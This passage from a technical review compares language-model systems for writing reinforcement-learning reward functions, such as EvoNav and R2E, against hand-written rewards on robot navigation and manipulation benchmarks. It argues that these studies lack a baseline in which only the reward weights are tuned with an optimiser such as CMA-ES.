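### Reward programs for robot navigation

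*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) returned to AutoRL's original problem, in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting anything. The simulated robot crosses a square 12 metres wide among up to 20 people, who avoid one another but ignore the robot. The search starts from a simplified version of the reward in CrowdNav++, an earlier navigation system. This starting reward contains a bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance to the goal. AutoRL's point-to-point template also had all three, so the two methods start from much the same knowledge.

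EvoNav saves computation by running quick tests on rewards before training full agents on them. A language model first evolves eight rewards over ten generations. The system scores each reward by checking whether it ranks recorded trips in the same order as simple rules that put success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. The rewards then go through 16 rounds of revision with small agents that train for only 8,000 steps. Only the last three rounds use full training of 10 million steps, for a total of 24 full runs across the eight rewards.

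The researchers trained the same kind of policy on each reward. These are the results in the harder setting, where people may change their destinations on the way.

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Intrusion time ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ (hand-written) | 89.35% | 7.88% | 4.18 |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 7.26 |
| CARD, another language-model method | 91.35% | 6.12% | 7.20 |
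| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 7.71 |

EvoNav had the most successes and the fewest collisions, while Eureka did worse than the hand-written reward. The last column measures the share of time the robot spends where it predicts people are about to walk. This share nearly doubled under EvoNav, and in the easier setting it rose from 3.06 to 8.89. Zhao and colleagues describe the evolved robot as keeping farther from crowds, but these figures indicate the opposite. Their simulated people never react to the robot, so the tests can't show whether real people would mind.

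Zhao and colleagues found that the evolved rewards increase the penalty steeply as the robot nears a person, and give more weight to heading straight for the goal near the end of the trip. Both weights change with the situation, which AutoRL's constant weights cannot do by themselves. But nobody tuned the numbers in the CrowdNav++ reward for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 3.9-point gain depended on the new form.

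Most of the success came from the low-compute tests. Success was 90.11% after the first stage, 92.93% after the second and 93.22% after full training, and the last increase is smaller than the reported variation of about 0.6 points. AutoRL could screen rewards in the same way, because checking how a reward ranks recorded trips requires no training, whatever form the reward has.

### Gains on the robot benchmarks

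*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these systems, which also writes rewards as free-form code and uses a task metric supplied by people. A language model fills three roles: the Explorer invents new terms, the Guardian makes cautious changes such as rescaling coefficients, and the Evolver combines good rewards. The system keeps the five best rewards found so far, whereas Eureka revises only the best of the previous round. A search trains up to 80 agents, in five rounds of 16.

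Chang and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks and report an average normalised score for six of them. On this scale, an agent trained only on the task metric scores 0 and one trained on the human reward scores 1. In the table, *RF-Agent* is a related system that searches a tree of reward revisions. The last column is calculated from the reported task scores.

| Method | Average over six tasks | Average without FrankaCabinet |
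|---|---|---|
| Human reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve (automatic metric) | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

One task dominates the averages. On FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm has to open a drawer, the human reward scored only 0.123 and R2E scored 1.0, so R2E's normalised score is 8.1. On the other five tasks, R2E's average advantage over the human rewards is 36%. Without FrankaCabinet, the order of the methods stays the same, but the improvements are much closer to what better weights might achieve. (REvolve's task scores average 1.97, slightly more than the reported 1.85.)

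The number of candidates also matters a good deal. On Ant, Chang and colleagues scored 4.83 with 16 candidates, 7.26 with 80 and 7.98 with 120, while the human expert's reward scored 6.33. The language-model code was worse than the expert's reward after one round, and the search needed several more rounds to pass it.

On a robot-hand task, rewards from the Guardian scored 18.8 on average, compared with 17.7 for the Evolver and 4.9 for the Explorer. A high average is expected because the Guardian always starts from the best reward so far, but the result still suggests that small numerical adjustments dependably improve a reward once the search has found a workable form.

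### Separating the terms from the weights

One compromise is to have a language model write the reward terms and tune their weights with a numerical optimiser such as CMA-ES. Several systems separate these two jobs, but they don't use a standard optimiser for the weights.

*Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) introduced ERFSL, in which a language model writes one reward component for each user requirement. The system tests and corrects each component separately before searching for weights. The initial weights put the components on the same scale. For example, if one component typically has a value of 100 and another 0.01, weights of 0.01 and 100 give them equal influence. The language model then reads summaries of the training results and proposes five new sets of weights at a time. The shorter account in *ERFSL*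 (2026) describes the same arrangement.

*RF-Agent* (2026) also uses a language model both to change the form of a reward and to adjust only its weights, with separate instructions for each. *MLREF* (2026) is closer to a numerical method. It maintains a pool of reusable reward modules and gives each one two credits, one based on the weight a language model assigns and the other on a correlation. A bandit rule, loosely similar to Google's Gaussian process bandit, then chooses which modules to use.

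Some evidence suggests that numerical optimisers would do the second job better. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a study of program optimisation for computer hardware, compared three language models with CMA-ES on standard five-dimensional test functions, and CMA-ES beat all three. The language models searched greedily around good settings they had already found, which is adequate when there are many good settings but fails when the best one is isolated. Five dimensions is about the size of AutoRL's smaller templates. However, reward weights have meaningful names, unlike the inputs of test functions, and this favours language models. A language model can guess that a collision should be penalised more than a single step, while CMA-ES has to find this out from trials. This would be a reason to use a language model for the ranges and starting point, and an optimiser for the rest.

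### The missing comparison

Eureka's baselines were the human rewards, the task metrics used directly as rewards, and L2R, none of which searched over weights as AutoRL does. The later experiments described here did not supply that comparison either. Hazra and colleagues came closest on robot-like tasks with their grid search, but did not match its budget to REvolve's. Cheng and colleagues matched budgets, but all their searches could change the reward's structure as well as its weights. The EvoNav and R2E experiments compared language-model methods with one another and with hand-written rewards at their original weights.

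Results from Dierkes and colleagues suggest that this omission matters. They increased the distance the Humanoid covered under SAC by 61% by tuning only the reward weights, compared with Eureka's average gain of 52%. The tasks, simulators and measures differ, and the gain was much smaller with PPO, which Eureka uses. Even so, an untuned human reward is too easy a baseline for judging the value of new terms.

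A proper test would be feasible. Researchers could take the human reward for each of Eureka's tasks, tune its weights with CMA-ES using the same number of training runs (400), and then train new agents on the winners from both searches. They could also freeze the terms that GPT-4 wrote and tune only the weights, which would show whether searches that write reward code choose poor weights. FrankaCabinet would be especially informative because the human reward does so badly there that either its terms are inadequate or its weights are far off, and the published results don't show which.
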